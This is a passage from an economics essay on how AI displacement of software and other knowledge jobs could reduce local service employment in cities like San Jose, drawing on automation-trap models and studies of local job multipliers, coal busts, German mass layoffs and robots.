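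**AI suppliers.** Fees paid to a distant supplier leave the local economy entirely, but the supplier's own city collects them from everywhere. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) applies this idea to countries, where only the share of the AI's intellectual property that foreigners own determines whether the profits stay in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so that city stands to gain from these fees. If 30 percent of each $50,000 in fees became pay for the supplier's local staff, they would take home $9,000 and spend $4,500 on local services. Fees from about ten automated jobs anywhere in the world would then make up for the service spending lost when one local engineer is displaced.

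The 30 percent figure is a guess, and much of what AI companies earn pays for chips, electricity and data centres in other places. Still, the calculation helps distinguish cities with similar scores on an exposure index. Durham and Washington are nearly as exposed as San Francisco, but they would mostly be paying fees to AI companies elsewhere.

Automation also affects suppliers differently than a closure does. A firm with half as many engineers needs less catering and cleaning, but still needs an auditor and a patent lawyer as long as its sales hold up. Agglomeration effects weaken less than they would if the firm left, although with fewer engineers in town, there are fewer people to hire and fewer who might start new companies.

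### When lost spending causes more automation

The formula treats the first job losses as given. If lost spending also leads other local firms to automate, as it can in Banerjee and Wang's model of law offices and design studios, the city loses more jobs than the formula predicts.

Each office in the model competes with a generic service that anyone can produce with AI alone, so it can charge extra only for better quality. An office that keeps its full team pays the same salaries in busy and quiet years, while an automated office saves part of those salaries but pays more in AI fees on each dollar of sales. Keeping the team is therefore worthwhile only if the office sells enough for the extra margin on its sales to exceed the salaries it could save.

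An office sells partly to clients outside the region, whose spending is fixed, and partly to local people, whose spending depends on local pay. Suppose each office has a payroll of $1 million and sells $1.5 million to outside clients, workers spend half their pay on the offices' services, and the owners live elsewhere. After AI fees, an office with a full team keeps 95 cents of each dollar of sales. An automated office keeps 65 cents and has replaced 55 percent of its team. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from the model's equations.

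| Per office | All offices keep their teams | All offices automate |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | $1,000,000 | $450,000 |
| Sales | $2,000,000 | $1,725,000 |
| Extra margin from having a full team | $600,000 | $517,500 |
| Salaries that automation saves | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Best choice for a single office | Keep the team | Stay automated |
| Profit | $900,000 | $671,250 |

Both columns are stable because no office gains by switching alone. In a region of full teams, an office that automated alone would give up $600,000 of margin to save $550,000. In an automated region, an office that rebuilt its team alone would spend $550,000 to gain $517,500. A region's outcome depends on where it starts and what its firms expect. If offices looked only at current profits, those able to reorganise would rebuild when more than about 39 percent of offices had teams and automate when fewer did. If they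 look ahead, a belief that others are about to automate can be enough to start a shift to automation.

With outside owners and fixed wages, two outcomes are possible only if AI replaces between 52 and 60 percent of each team. Below that range every office keeps its team, and above it every office automates. The upper limit is the extra margin per dollar of sales times the ratio of sales to payroll, or 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The lower limit is the upper limit divided by 1 plus the extra margin times the share of pay that workers spend locally, or 0.6 / 1.15 = 0.52. With an extra margin of 10 cents per dollar instead of 30, the range would run only from 19 to 20 percent, so the trap is a serious possibility only if human teams earn much better margins than AI does.

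Flexible wages narrow the range further. When many offices automate, displaced specialists compete for work and accept lower pay, which makes a team cheaper to rebuild. But lower pay also reduces local spending, so the trap can persist if wages fall only modestly.

In the model, local ownership can make the trap more likely, even though it returns some of the saved salaries to the region as dividends. With the same ratio of sales to payroll, full local ownership widens the range in the example to between 47 and 60 percent. An automated office sends 35 cents of every dollar of sales to the AI supplier, compared with 5 cents for an office with a team, and this money leaves the region whoever owns the office.

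Banerjee and Wang propose a payment from automated firms to firms that keep their teams as a way out of the trap. In the example, one more team adds $275,000 to local sales, of which about $200,000 stays in the region as wages and profits if a quarter of offices have teams. Under the scheme, each automated office pays about $50,000 and each office with a team receives about $150,000, which makes keeping a team worth $200,000 more than it otherwise would be. There are three times as many automated offices, so the payments cancel out and the government spends nothing. The payments end once every office has rebuilt its team.

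Governments already run schemes like this for electric cars. In China, carmakers that sold too few of them paid other carmakers 10.9 billion yuan for credits in 2021. But counting electric cars is much easier than deciding whether a law office has replaced half its team or just had a bad year. Rebuilding teams also costs money, and if few teams survive and the cost is high, letting automation finish can be the better choice even in the model.

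Apple's decisions fall outside this loop because it sells mostly to people elsewhere. But Banerjee and Wang also consider a region where some firms automate simply because it is profitable and others do so only when their market shrinks, which better describes a software city. In the example, a law office with a team would automate if its sales fell by more than about 8 percent. Software layoffs could cause such a fall, and the city would then lose jobs for paralegals as well as waiters, even though the AI available to law offices had not improved.

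### When automating is always the best choice

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the same loss of spending and reaches a bleaker result. In its model, identical firms sell to the same customers, some of whom are the firms' own workers. Each firm chooses what fraction of its jobs to automate, and each further job is harder to automate than the last.

Suppose a worker costs $100,000 a year and AI does the same work for $30,000. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay, and people spend half their income on the industry's products. Automating one job saves the firm $70,000 and costs the industry $35,000 in sales. If there are ten firms, the one that automates loses only a tenth of those sales, $3,500, so it gains $66,500, while the ten firms together gain $35,000. Both gains are before the cost of fitting AI into the work. Each firm therefore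 automates more than would be best for all of them. With a great many firms and the same values, the firms would automate twice as much as they would if they decided together.

If AI cost $80,000 instead, each firm would still gain $16,500 by automating a job, but the firms as a group would lose $15,000. No firm gains by holding back, because it would still lose sales when its rivals lay off workers, and it would give up its own savings.

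In Banerjee and Wang's model, teams are a fixed cost, so whether a team pays for itself depends on how busy the market is, and therefore on what other firms do. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, automating a job saves the same amount however many jobs rivals have cut, so there is only one outcome. If firms could settle on keeping their teams, a temporary transfer is enough to get them there. But when each firm always gains by automating further, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only an automation tax fully corrects the excess job cuts, and it has to last until displaced workers recover their income. Retraining and worker share ownership reduce the problem, while a universal basic income and a tax on profits don't change each firm's decision.

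In the ten-firm example, the tax would be $31,500 a year per automated job. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* lists several such ideas, including a proposal by Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, for a 10 percent surcharge on AI usage fees. At an AI cost of $30,000, the surcharge would be $3,000, about a tenth of the tax required in the model.

### Do the assumptions fit a software city?

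Nobody has tested either model against data from AI layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the evidence would be profits falling across an industry while it lays off large numbers of people. They add that too few workers have been displaced so far for this to show, and they present their result as a weakness in the economy that may or may not matter.

The model fits San Jose poorly because it depends on displaced workers having been customers of the industry that displaced them. If software engineers spent 2 percent of their income on their own industry's products instead of half, each displaced engineer would cost the industry $1,400 in sales, of which one firm out of ten would bear $140. Software firms would then have almost no reason of their own to regret automating. The harm to restaurants and hairdressers would be just as large, so an automation tax might still be justified, but it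 would protect waiters and their employers and do little for software profits.

Customers get little of the saving in either model. In Banerjee and Wang's model, offices charge as much as competition from the AI service allows, and buyers pay the same for a given quality whether or not an office automates. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, prices fall only because customers have less money. If competition led firms to pass lower costs on to local clients, as in the case of the San Jose lawyers who draft wills, more of the money would stay in the city than either model implies. Banerjee and Wang also hold spending by outside clients fixed, but a design studio that lowered its prices might win more work from other regions, and some of that income would replace the lost salaries.

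Both models depend most on the assumption that re-employment is limited. In the law office example, the automated outcome stops being stable if displaced specialists replace more than about 39 percent of their lost earnings and keep spending that income locally. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, excess automation shrinks as workers recover more of their income and disappears if they recover all of it. If new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in past mass layoffs had large and lasting falls in earnings. Most of that evidence predates AI, and there is little yet on what displaced knowledge workers earn afterwards.

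The effect on a city also depends on where workers spend their new pay. An engineer who takes a remote job with a company in Texas and stays in San Jose is still a customer of local restaurants. If the engineer instead moves to Texas for an equally good job, those restaurants lose a customer even though the engineer is no worse off.

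## How many service jobs depend on each tradable job

Published estimates of the local multiplier range from about 0.3 to nearly 7, compared with the 0.75 estimated from household spending alone for a displaced engineer. Nearly all the studies assume that losing a tradable job removes as many local service jobs as gaining one adds, and whether that is true is a separate question.

### Moretti's estimate

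Most later work starts from a study that Moretti published in 2010. Moretti and Thulin's paper repeats its US results. The details of the 2010 study's method are known largely because Moretti shared the files behind the main result with van Dijk, who described them in a 2015 replication, *Local Multipliers In United States Cities*.

The data come from the US censuses of 1980, 1990 and 2000. They give 464 observations, each of which is one metropolitan area over one decade. Moretti treated manufacturing as tradable and nearly everything else outside government and the military as local, and then estimated this relationship:

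growth in local jobs = a + β × growth in manufacturing jobs + an adjustment for the decade

The estimate of β was 0.335, so a city whose manufacturing jobs grew by 10 percent gained about 3.3 percent more local jobs. To turn percentages into jobs, Moretti multiplied β by the number of local jobs per manufacturing job, which was about 4.75 in 1990. This gives 1.59 extra local jobs for each added manufacturing job (0.335 × 4.75).

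Moretti used a shift-share design to isolate outside shocks to each city's factories. Without this step, the same data give a multiplier of 2.6. The standard error of the shift-share estimate, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, is 0.26, which suggests a true average between about 1.1 and 2.1.

The study's results for particular kinds of job are much less certain. Moretti reported 2.5 local jobs for each skilled tradable job and 1.0 for each unskilled one, where "skilled" meant at least some college education. But the standard error on the skilled figure is 1.54, so the data are consistent with anything from a small negative effect to more than five jobs. Graduates' jobs may well support more local service jobs than factory jobs do, but this result is weak evidence for that.

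Bartik and Sotherland object to the conversion from percentages to jobs. Suppose two cities each have 47,500 local jobs, but one has 10,000 manufacturing jobs and the other has 5,000. If manufacturing grows by 10 percent in both, Moretti's equation predicts about 1,590 new local jobs in each. That is 1.6 per new manufacturing job in the first city and 3.2 in the second. Nothing in the theory suggests that a new manufacturing job should support twice as many local jobs in a city with half as much manufacturing.

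### What changed in van Dijk's replications

A 2014 working paper by van Dijk put the multiplier at 1.02 and blamed five of Moretti's assumptions for the difference. The 2015 replication reproduced the 1.59 exactly and then changed the method in steps:

| Change to Moretti's method | Extra local jobs per tradable job |
|---|---|
| None | 1.59 |
| Count geographically concentrated services, such as finance in New York, as tradable; stop counting farming and mining as local; use both decades to convert percentages into jobs | 1.03 |
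| Weight each city by its size at the start of each decade | 1.49 |
| Leave the city itself out of the national growth rates | 1.38 |
| All of these together | 0.84 |

The final figure has a standard error of 0.30, so its plausible range, roughly 0.25 to 1.4, overlaps with Moretti's. The replication shows that the original result is fragile, but it doesn't rule out a multiplier a little above one.

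Economists disagree about whether to leave a city out of the national growth figures. Van Dijk did so because a large city's own growth affects those figures. Bartik and Sotherland answer that leaving it out may make the problem worse. When Silicon Valley attracts software firms, some of them come from places like Austin, so growth in the rest of the country also depends on what happens in Silicon Valley. The choice matters little for a typical city, but for the few places that dominate American software, neither method isolates a shock from outside the city.

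Van Dijk also found errors in the results by type of worker. Moretti had reported that one unskilled tradable job creates 3.3 unskilled local jobs, but his conversion used all local jobs instead of only the unskilled ones. Correcting this gives 1.6. Under the revised method, skilled tradable jobs had a multiplier of 1.5 and unskilled tradable jobs 0.6, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

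Weak instruments are part of the problem. A shift-share design works only if the predicted change in tradable jobs closely follows the actual change. Otherwise, the estimates can be badly off, and the reported margins of error may be too narrow. Economists often want a score of at least 10 on a standard test of this link. Moretti's main result scored 69, but the split by skill scored 13 with Moretti's method and 7 with van Dijk's.

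The 2017 van Dijk article then estimated 1.6 to 1.7, close to Moretti's original figure. It reports the same result whichever way the regression measures growth, so that choice is unlikely to explain the gap from 0.84. The other possible explanations are the data, how jobs are classified as tradable or local, and the instrument. In the replication, such choices each moved the figure by 0.1 to 0.6, and a few changes in the opposite direction could double 0.84.

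The article finds a higher figure for high-wage jobs and no detectable effect for low-wage ones. This is easier to reconcile with the failed result for skilled workers than it looks, because spending on local services depends on workers' pay rather than their schooling. Moretti's data count a clerk with one year of college as skilled, whatever the job pays.

### Yearly changes and ten-year changes

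Bartik and Sotherland used yearly data for 979 industries in 691 commuting zones between 1998 and 2016, and allowed each outside shock to affect employment for five more years. In their main estimate, a gain of 1,000 jobs led to about 490 extra jobs in the same year, 1,030 after two years and 610 after five. The number fell because higher rents and wages had pushed some employers out. Across different definitions of a local labour market and different weightings, the long-run gain was between 300 and 800 extra jobs.

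These numbers are not quite comparable to Moretti's. They count extra jobs of every kind, minus any that other exporters cut because the city became more expensive, and the initial gain can be in any industry, including restaurants. The data also leave out the self-employed and most government workers, such as hairdressers who rent a chair and public school teachers. Including them would probably raise the figure somewhat.

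Most other studies compare a city at the beginning and end of a decade. Bartik and Sotherland show why this can mislead in places with booms and busts. Suppose each tradable job supports 0.5 other local jobs in its first year, 1.0 in its second and 0.5 in its third. A city's software firms cut 100 jobs in the first year, add 300 in the second and cut 100 in the third. By the end of the third year, the effects on other jobs are −50, +300 and −50, a net gain of 200. Software firms have gained 100 jobs overall, so comparing only the start and end would give two other jobs per software job, although the true figure was never above one.

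The error can go either way. Bartik and Sotherland's ten-year comparisons on their own data gave estimates from −0.1 (1998–2008) to 0.6 (2005–2015).

Broad industry categories raise estimates of the multiplier. With 87 industries instead of 979, the long-run estimate rose from 0.56 to 0.78. A city with many firms in a fast-growing broad category also tends to have many in the fastest-growing industries within it. The coarse data don't capture that extra growth, so the regression attributes the resulting jobs to the multiplier.

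Osman and Kemeny (2022), in *Local job multipliers revisited*, tried to fix several of these problems, including weak instruments and samples limited to populous places. They found that each new tradable job in the United States adds half a local job. Two careful American studies, theirs and Bartik and Sotherland's, now have results near 0.5. However, Osman and Kemeny found larger multipliers in larger cities, while Bartik and Sotherland found little difference once a commuting zone had more than about 10,000 jobs.

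### Where "five jobs" comes from

Moretti estimated that each high-tech job supports 4.9 other local jobs, or 5.9 if the original job is counted. Policymakers have long used the estimate, and it is the basis for the 60,000 service jobs credited to Apple.

According to Lee and Clarke's *Do low-skilled workers gain from high-tech employment growth?*, high-tech in that study meant machinery and computing equipment, electrical machinery and professional equipment, which are all factory industries. Moretti's rule classed software and finance as local services, along with restaurants, because they were outside manufacturing. When computer factories grew in a city and software firms opened around them, the regression counted the programmers among the local jobs that the factory workers supported.

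Between 1980 and 2000, the period Moretti's data cover, the number of Americans in computer and data processing services with incomes in the top tenth rose from 61,000 to 459,000. Some of the five jobs were therefore probably the kind of work that AI now threatens. If the estimate counts programmers as local service workers, it can't measure how many waiters depend on each programmer.

Converting percentages to jobs adds to the uncertainty because high-tech industries are small. If a city has 20 local jobs for each high-tech job, a β of 0.25 means that each new high-tech job adds five local jobs, and a β of 0.10 means that it adds two. The estimates would then differ only in whether local employment grows by 2.5 percent or 1 percent when high-tech employment grows by 10 percent. A modest influence that the method fails to remove, such as graduates moving to pleasant cities, could account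 for that difference.

The Bay Area Council Economic Institute's *Local Multipliers in the High-Technology Sector* (2022) estimated 4.4 local jobs per high-tech job between 1999 and 2019, which is close to Moretti's number. Its definition of high-tech includes software publishers and computer services, along with drug makers, engineering firms and oil extraction. It uses Moretti's percentage method, reports no margin of error and predicts each city's growth from the national growth of the high-tech sector as a whole. Because there is only one national growth rate per decade, the method mostly compares cities that already had a lot of high-tech work with cities that had little, so the estimate also includes growth in the high-tech cities that had other causes. The institute belongs to a San Francisco-area business association, which has an interest in a large estimate.

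Bartik and Sotherland found that each high-tech job supported about one extra job. They counted an industry as high-tech if scientists, engineers and technicians made up at least twice the national average share of its staff. The effect lasted, probably because of agglomeration, whereas in other industries it faded after two years as costs rose. In commuting zones where high-tech industries already employed more than about 15 percent of workers, each high-tech job supported close to two extra jobs.

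San Jose, which has the highest share, seems to belong in that group. But the definition includes car making, so Detroit and Kokomo, Indiana, also rank as high-tech clusters, and the result may depend as much on car towns as on software towns. When Bartik and Sotherland gave larger places more weight, the advantage of high-tech jobs was no longer statistically significant. The narrower definitions, which are closer to what most people would call tech, didn't show a clear advantage either, but those estimates were imprecise because they covered fewer jobs.

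Osman and Kemeny estimate that each high-tech job supports less than one other local job. They also found that tradable industries with higher pay support more local jobs, which agrees with van Dijk's result for high-wage workers. Apple's 12,000 workers would support 24,000 other jobs at two each, but fewer than 12,000 at Osman and Kemeny's estimate.

### Results from other countries

Moretti and Thulin repeated the analysis for Sweden between 1995 and 2007 and found 0.48 local jobs for each tradable job, under a third of the American figure. They expected a smaller effect because Swedes move less and have more generous unemployment benefits, which makes it harder for local employers to hire without raising pay. Yet each tradable worker with a university-level education supported about three local jobs, and each job in high-tech manufacturing about one. The gap is odd, since more than half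 the workers in Swedish high-tech manufacturing had a university-level education by 2007. Programmers count as local service workers here too.

Other estimates vary just as widely. Wang and Chanda (2016), in *Manufacturing Growth and Local Multipliers in China*, found 0.34 local jobs per manufacturing job in Chinese cities between 2000 and 2010. *Local High-Tech Job Multipliers in Europe* reports up to five jobs in less-skilled services for each worker in a high-skilled occupation. The effect was larger in regions with lower output per person, many less-skilled workers and high immigration, where employers can fill new service jobs cheaply. San Jose only partly fits this pattern, because it has high immigration but is one of the richest places in the world.

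*Local multipliers*, by What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, gives averages across studies of 0.9 local jobs per tradable job, 2.5 per high-skilled job and 1.9 per tech job. The comparable figure for public-sector jobs is 0.25 private-sector jobs each. The review dates from May 2019, so it does not include Osman and Kemeny's later, lower estimates. Most of the studies also borrowed Moretti's method, and averaging them does not remove any errors they share.

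### Estimates closer to software and finance

Lee and Clarke studied jobs closer to those AI might displace. Using data from 182 British local labour markets between 2009 and 2015, they separated "digital economy" firms, mainly software and other computing services, from other high-tech industries. Each job in the two groups combined supported about 0.7 local jobs. Each digital economy job supported about 0.6, though that estimate was only weakly significant, and each job in other high-tech industries, such as pharmaceuticals, supported about 1.2.

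About six of every seven local jobs created went to people in the least qualified third of the population. Many of the jobs paid badly, and average wages for this group fell even as more of its members found work.

Lee and Clarke also tried to isolate outside shocks using the locations of art and design schools founded before the First World War, which may have left some towns with stronger technical traditions. This gave a multiplier of about two, which they treat as an upper limit because the estimate is less precise. Their main figure may be too low for an American city. They counted only construction and the most evenly spread services as local, and they note that many British workers commute in from neighbouring areas and take their pay home. Britain's public health service also expands less readily than private clinics when local incomes rise.

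Grabner's *In Service of Affluence?* sorts workers by income instead of industry. It covers 722 American commuting zones from 1980 to 2018 and estimates what happens when a zone gains a tradable worker whose income is in the top tenth nationally. This group fits the definition of knowledge work better than the group in any other estimate. In 2018 it had 5.4 million workers, about a sixth of them in computing services, and the next largest groups were in management consulting, law and finance.

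Each tradable worker in the top tenth by income appeared to support 6.7 local jobs, the highest estimate of any study here. The estimate fell to 2.7 when the regression left out lower-paid tradable workers, each of whom appeared to reduce local employment by 2.5 jobs. Grabner suggests that these lower-paid workers may crowd others out of the housing market, or that the negative figure reflects people moving into service jobs after factory layoffs.

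A real firm employs workers from both groups. If half of a software firm's staff are in the top tenth and the other half are below it, Grabner's two figures imply (6.7 − 2.5) / 2 = 2.1 local jobs per employee. That is close to Bartik and Sotherland's figure for tech clusters and van Dijk's for high-wage workers, but the match depends on the assumed mix of staff.

Grabner estimates that only 0.67 of the 6.7 local jobs were in low-paid service occupations that need no college education. Shop and sales staff accounted for 0.45, childcare workers for 0.22 and housekeepers for 0.13, while packers lost jobs. The estimate for cooks, waiters and other food workers was 0.07, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. The other six jobs must be mostly in better-paid local occupations, which include nurses, teachers, builders and lawyers with local clients.

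Grabner's estimate of 0.67 low-paid jobs is close to the British result of about 0.6 jobs for the least qualified. The match could be luck, since the two studies define their groups differently and the true figure in Grabner's study could plausibly range from near zero to 1.3. Still, the number of low-paid service jobs that depend on each well-paid tradable job may be less disputed than the total number of service jobs that do.

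The table puts the estimates on one scale, as extra jobs not counting the tradable job itself.

| Study | Place and period | Average tradable job | High-tech or high-paid job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti's 2010 study | US, 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 2.5 skilled, 4.9 high-tech manufacturing |
| van Dijk, 2015 replication | US, 1980–2000 | 0.8 | 1.5 skilled, not significant |
| van Dijk, 2017 article | US | 1.6–1.7 | 2.0–2.3 high-wage |
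| Bartik and Sotherland | US, 1998–2016 | 0.3–0.8 | About 1; near 2 in clusters |
| Osman and Kemeny | US | 0.5 | Below 1 high-tech |
| Bay Area Council Economic Institute | US, 1999–2019 | – | 4.4 high-tech |
| Grabner | US, 1980–2018 | – | 6.7 top-tenth income |
| Moretti and Thulin | Sweden, 1995–2007 | 0.5 | 3 graduate, 1 high-tech manufacturing |
| Lee and Clarke | Britain, 2009–2015 | – | 0.7 tech, 0.6 digital |

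For a software or finance job in an American city, a reasonable estimate is about 0.6 to 2 local service jobs. The lower end comes from the British digital economy and the upper end from American tech clusters and high-wage workers. The engineer's 0.75, which counts only household spending, falls within this range. Figures of four or more all depend on converting percentages into job counts for small industries, on counting software as a local service, or on Grabner's awkward negative effect for lower-paid workers.

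### Net losses and displaced jobs

The multiplier also has to be applied to the right number of jobs. Bartik and Sotherland give an example in which a city attracts 1,000 factory jobs. Rents and wages rise, and other factories cut 250 jobs, so manufacturing gains only 750. Local services also gain 750. Moretti's method compares the two net gains, which gives one service job per factory job. Dividing the service gain by the 1,000 jobs the city attracted gives 0.75.

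The number of local jobs per tradable job can differ a lot depending on how the change in tradable jobs is measured. According to Bartik and Sotherland, a later study by van Dijk covering 1990 to 2014 found 1.4 local jobs for each tradable job actually gained or lost, but 0.9 for each job in the outside shock.

Job losses from AI would reverse the example. If AI displaces 1,000 software workers, and lower rents and wages allow a medical device maker and other exporters to hire 250 people, the city loses 750 tradable jobs on net. Multiplying the 1,000 displaced jobs by a figure from Moretti's method would then overstate the service jobs lost by a third. If the software industry is a cluster that weakens as it shrinks, the other exporters may cut jobs too, and the same calculation would understate the loss.

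## What happened when places lost their export jobs

Most of these multipliers are estimated by pooling cities that gained tradable jobs with cities that lost them, but losses may not mirror gains. Builders may lose more work when a city shrinks than they gained when it grew, because a shrinking city already has more houses and shops than it can use. Employers also find it easier to raise pay than to cut it, so wages in a declining city may not fall enough to attract new firms. But savings, severance pay and unemployment benefit can sustain spending for a while.

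### Coal counties in a boom and a bust

Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2004), in *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust*, used the same method to measure a gain and a loss of mining jobs in the coal counties of Appalachia. In the 1970s, new regulations and the oil embargo raised the price of coal, and the number of mining jobs in these counties grew by 6.8 percent a year. From 1983 to 1989, after oil prices had fallen and mines had opened in the western United States, the number fell by 7.8 percent a year.

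The study compares 32 counties that got at least a tenth of their earnings from coal in 1969 with 139 counties of similar size, in the same four states, that had no coal. Between 1978 and 1982, when coal prices were fairly stable, total employment grew at almost the same rate in both groups, so the gaps in other years probably came from coal. The comparison accounts for any recession that hit both groups equally, but not for one that hit factories hardest, because manufacturing provided 28 percent of earnings in the comparison counties and only 15 percent in the coal counties. A factory slump in the 1980s would have made the coal bust look milder than it was.

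Black and colleagues counted construction, retail and services as local:

| Extra local jobs per mining job | Gained in the boom | Lost in the bust |
|---|---|---|
| Measured from year to year | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Measured over five years | 0.72 | 1.10 |

Each mining job lost in the bust eliminated about twice as many local jobs as each mining job added in the boom had created when measured yearly, and about one and a half times as many over five years. Each yearly estimate has a standard error of 0.094, so if the two are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in five. The five-year figures are probably the better guide to the full effect, since shops take time to open and close, but they are reported without margins of error.

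Construction explains part of the difference. Building employment grew 2.3 percentage points a year faster in coal counties than elsewhere during the boom and 4.3 points slower during the bust. The gap between boom and bust remained when Black and colleagues left construction out. Service employment showed no detectable gain from the boom but grew 1.4 points a year more slowly in the bust. The researchers suspect migration is one cause, because many more people left in the 1980s than had arrived in the 1970s, and they took their spending with them.

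People who kept their jobs also lost income. Among men aged 25 to 55, pay outside mining fell by between 9 and 10 percent relative to the comparison areas during the 1980s, and pay in retail by about 13 percent. Cheaper labour did not lead other exporters in the coal counties to hire more, unlike the medical device maker in the earlier example. The estimated effect on manufacturing was about 0.01 jobs per mining job in the bust, which is indistinguishable from zero.

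### A second coal bust

Appalachian mining collapsed again after 2011, when power stations switched to cheap natural gas. Nason, Scavette and Stephens (2026), in *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures*, compared 81 counties that had a net loss of mines between 2011 and 2016 with 39 coal counties that did not. Geology largely determined which mines survived, and the two groups had followed similar paths for a decade beforehand. The counties with closures had 4 percent fewer jobs by 2016, and 6 percent fewer by 2021, than they would otherwise have had.

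The study reports 0.6 other jobs lost per coal job after five years and 1.0 after ten. The five-year figure is lower than the 1.10 from the 1980s. Nason and colleagues conclude that the multiplier has grown, but they compare their ten-year figure with a 1980s figure of 0.35 that measures changes from one year to the next.

Their multiplier may also be too low, because their regression divides the jobs lost by the number of coal jobs in 2011, and the counties kept some of those coal jobs. Coal employment fell by 57 percent across the whole sample. If it fell by the same share in the counties with closures, their total loss of 1.6 jobs per 2011 coal job becomes about 2.8 per coal job lost (1.6 / 0.57), or 1.8 not counting the coal job itself. So it is unclear whether the multiplier rose or fell between the two busts.

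Their explanation for a larger multiplier is still useful for thinking about software engineers, who, like coal miners, earn far more than most of their neighbours. Average pay in coal mining was 53 percent above other local pay in 1986 and 102 percent above it in 2011. If a displaced miner earns nothing, the lost pay grows from 1.53 to 2.02 times the local average, or by about a third. If the miner takes an average local job instead, the loss is only the premium, which nearly doubled.

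Lost household spending seems to have been only part of the problem, judging by which sectors shrank. Employment fell by 16 percent in office support and waste services, 13 percent in transport and warehousing, 9 percent in finance and insurance, and 6 percent in retail. Many of the transport and support firms probably worked for the mines. Kraynak (2025), in *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Demand Shocks for Coal Country*, also found that the losses fell mainly on mining and adjacent industries. Suppliers should lose fewer jobs when a software firm automates, because the firm stays open.

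### Mass layoffs in West Germany

Mining counties are rural and depend on one product. *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2017) covers larger and more varied economies. It identifies 62 cases between 1981 and 2004 in which a plant in the tradable sector cut at least 500 jobs. The plants had 8,123 workers on average and paid about 27 percent more than others in the same district. The typical layoff removed 1,702 jobs, or 1.9 percent of all jobs in the district.

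The study matched each district with one that had a similar mix of industries, ages and skills but no such layoff. Four years later, the district with the layoff had 3.7 percent fewer jobs than its match, almost double the original loss. Services and other local employers had cut 1.4 percent of their jobs. These employers made up 54 percent of employment, so their cuts amounted to about 0.76 percent of the district's jobs (0.54 × 1.4). Dividing this by the 1.9 percent lost in the layoff gives a multiplier of 0.40.

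Employment at other tradable firms fell by 3.5 percent, more than in local services, and by 5 percent at those in the same broad industry as the plant that made the layoffs. Gathmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to weaker agglomeration effects. Wages hardly changed, so the area did not attract other exporters with cheaper labour. If San Jose works the same way, layoffs at one large software company would lead other software companies to cut jobs before restaurants cut many.

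The right multiplier depends on which job losses it is applied to. The 0.40 multiplier is the number of service jobs lost per job cut in the original layoff, including service jobs lost because other exporters shrank. The tradable sector as a whole lost 7.4 percent of its jobs, or about 3.4 percent of all jobs in the district. Per job lost across the whole sector, the multiplier is about 0.2. If a forecaster's total already includes knock-on losses at other software firms, applying 0.40 to it would count some service jobs twice.

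Two results suggest that the German recession of 1993 did not cause the extra job losses, although 39 percent of the layoffs happened in the years around it. Employment at other firms fell by similar amounts in both groups of districts in the year of the layoff, so the recession seems to have hit them about equally. The extra losses at other firms began only a year later, whereas a local slump would probably have hit every firm at once. Gathmann and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2020 and later issued a correction, so the final figures may differ from these.

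*Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*, by vom Berge and Schmillen (2023), is more hopeful. It uses the exact locations of German workplaces and finds that effects on nearby employers significantly reduced the net job loss from mass layoffs. Gathmann and colleagues argue that an earlier version of that work found no harmful spillovers because it covered much smaller layoffs, including some at ordinary firms. Nearby employers can absorb 50 engineers more easily than 1,700. AI could displace a few workers at each of many firms, but a city would have to absorb all of them at about the same time.

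The German multiplier may be lower than an American city's would be. Many of the displaced workers were over 50 and qualified for severance pay and early retirement, which would have helped them keep spending. But four years later, displaced workers were still almost 40 percentage points less likely than workers in the matched districts to have a job covered by social security.

### Import competition and computers

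Chinese imports and computers both replaced American workers from the 1990s onwards, and economists often treat them as one force. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2012) separates them across the 722 commuting zones. It measures exposure to trade by the growth in competing Chinese imports per worker. In Providence, Rhode Island, these imports grew by $2,500 per worker between 1991 and 2000 and by $5,140 between 2000 and 2007, compared with $210 and $540 in New Orleans. The paper measures exposure to computers by the share of workers in routine jobs that are easy to computerise, such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production.

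Places exposed to Chinese imports lost many jobs, particularly in manufacturing but also in clerical and managerial work. Employment did not fall overall in places exposed to computers, but workers there moved out of routine clerical and production jobs into professional and managerial work or into low-paid manual and service work. Autor and colleagues also found that the effect of computers shifted over time from automating factories towards processing information in service industries.

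The computer result is the most encouraging precedent for office work, because for two decades technology took over clerical tasks without reducing total employment in the places that specialised in them. But many bookkeepers and clerks serve local clients and earn much less than software engineers, so losing those jobs takes less money out of a city. Generative AI also now reaches professional work, which expanded as routine work shrank.

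Charles, Hurst and Schwartz (2018), in *The Transformation of Manufacturing and the Decline in U.S. Employment*, studied manufacturing decline from all causes, not only trade. Between 2000 and 2017, American factories cut about 5.5 million jobs while their output rose by at least 5 percent, a pattern that looks more like automation than factory closures. Using a shift-share design, they estimated that a 10 percentage point fall in a place's manufacturing share lowered the employment rate by 3.7 points among men aged 21 to 55 and by 2.7 points among women. Manufacturing losses unrelated to trade were about as harmful as those caused by Chinese imports.

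These employment rates reflect both factory workers who found no new job and service workers who lost theirs, so they don't give a local multiplier. The effect of a loss also seems to depend on the period. Using the same method, Charles and colleagues found that local manufacturing losses had little effect on employment rates in the 1980s, when workers were more willing to move away. Those who moved protected their own incomes, but local shops lost them as customers, which employment rates don't show.

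### Robots

Industrial robots are the nearest precedent for AI. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated the effect of robots on the same 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. Its shift-share design used the spread of robots through 19 industries in several European countries that had adopted them earlier.

Over this period, the United States added about one robot for every thousand workers. In the average commuting zone, that increase lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone with no exposure. Each extra robot reduced local employment by about six jobs.

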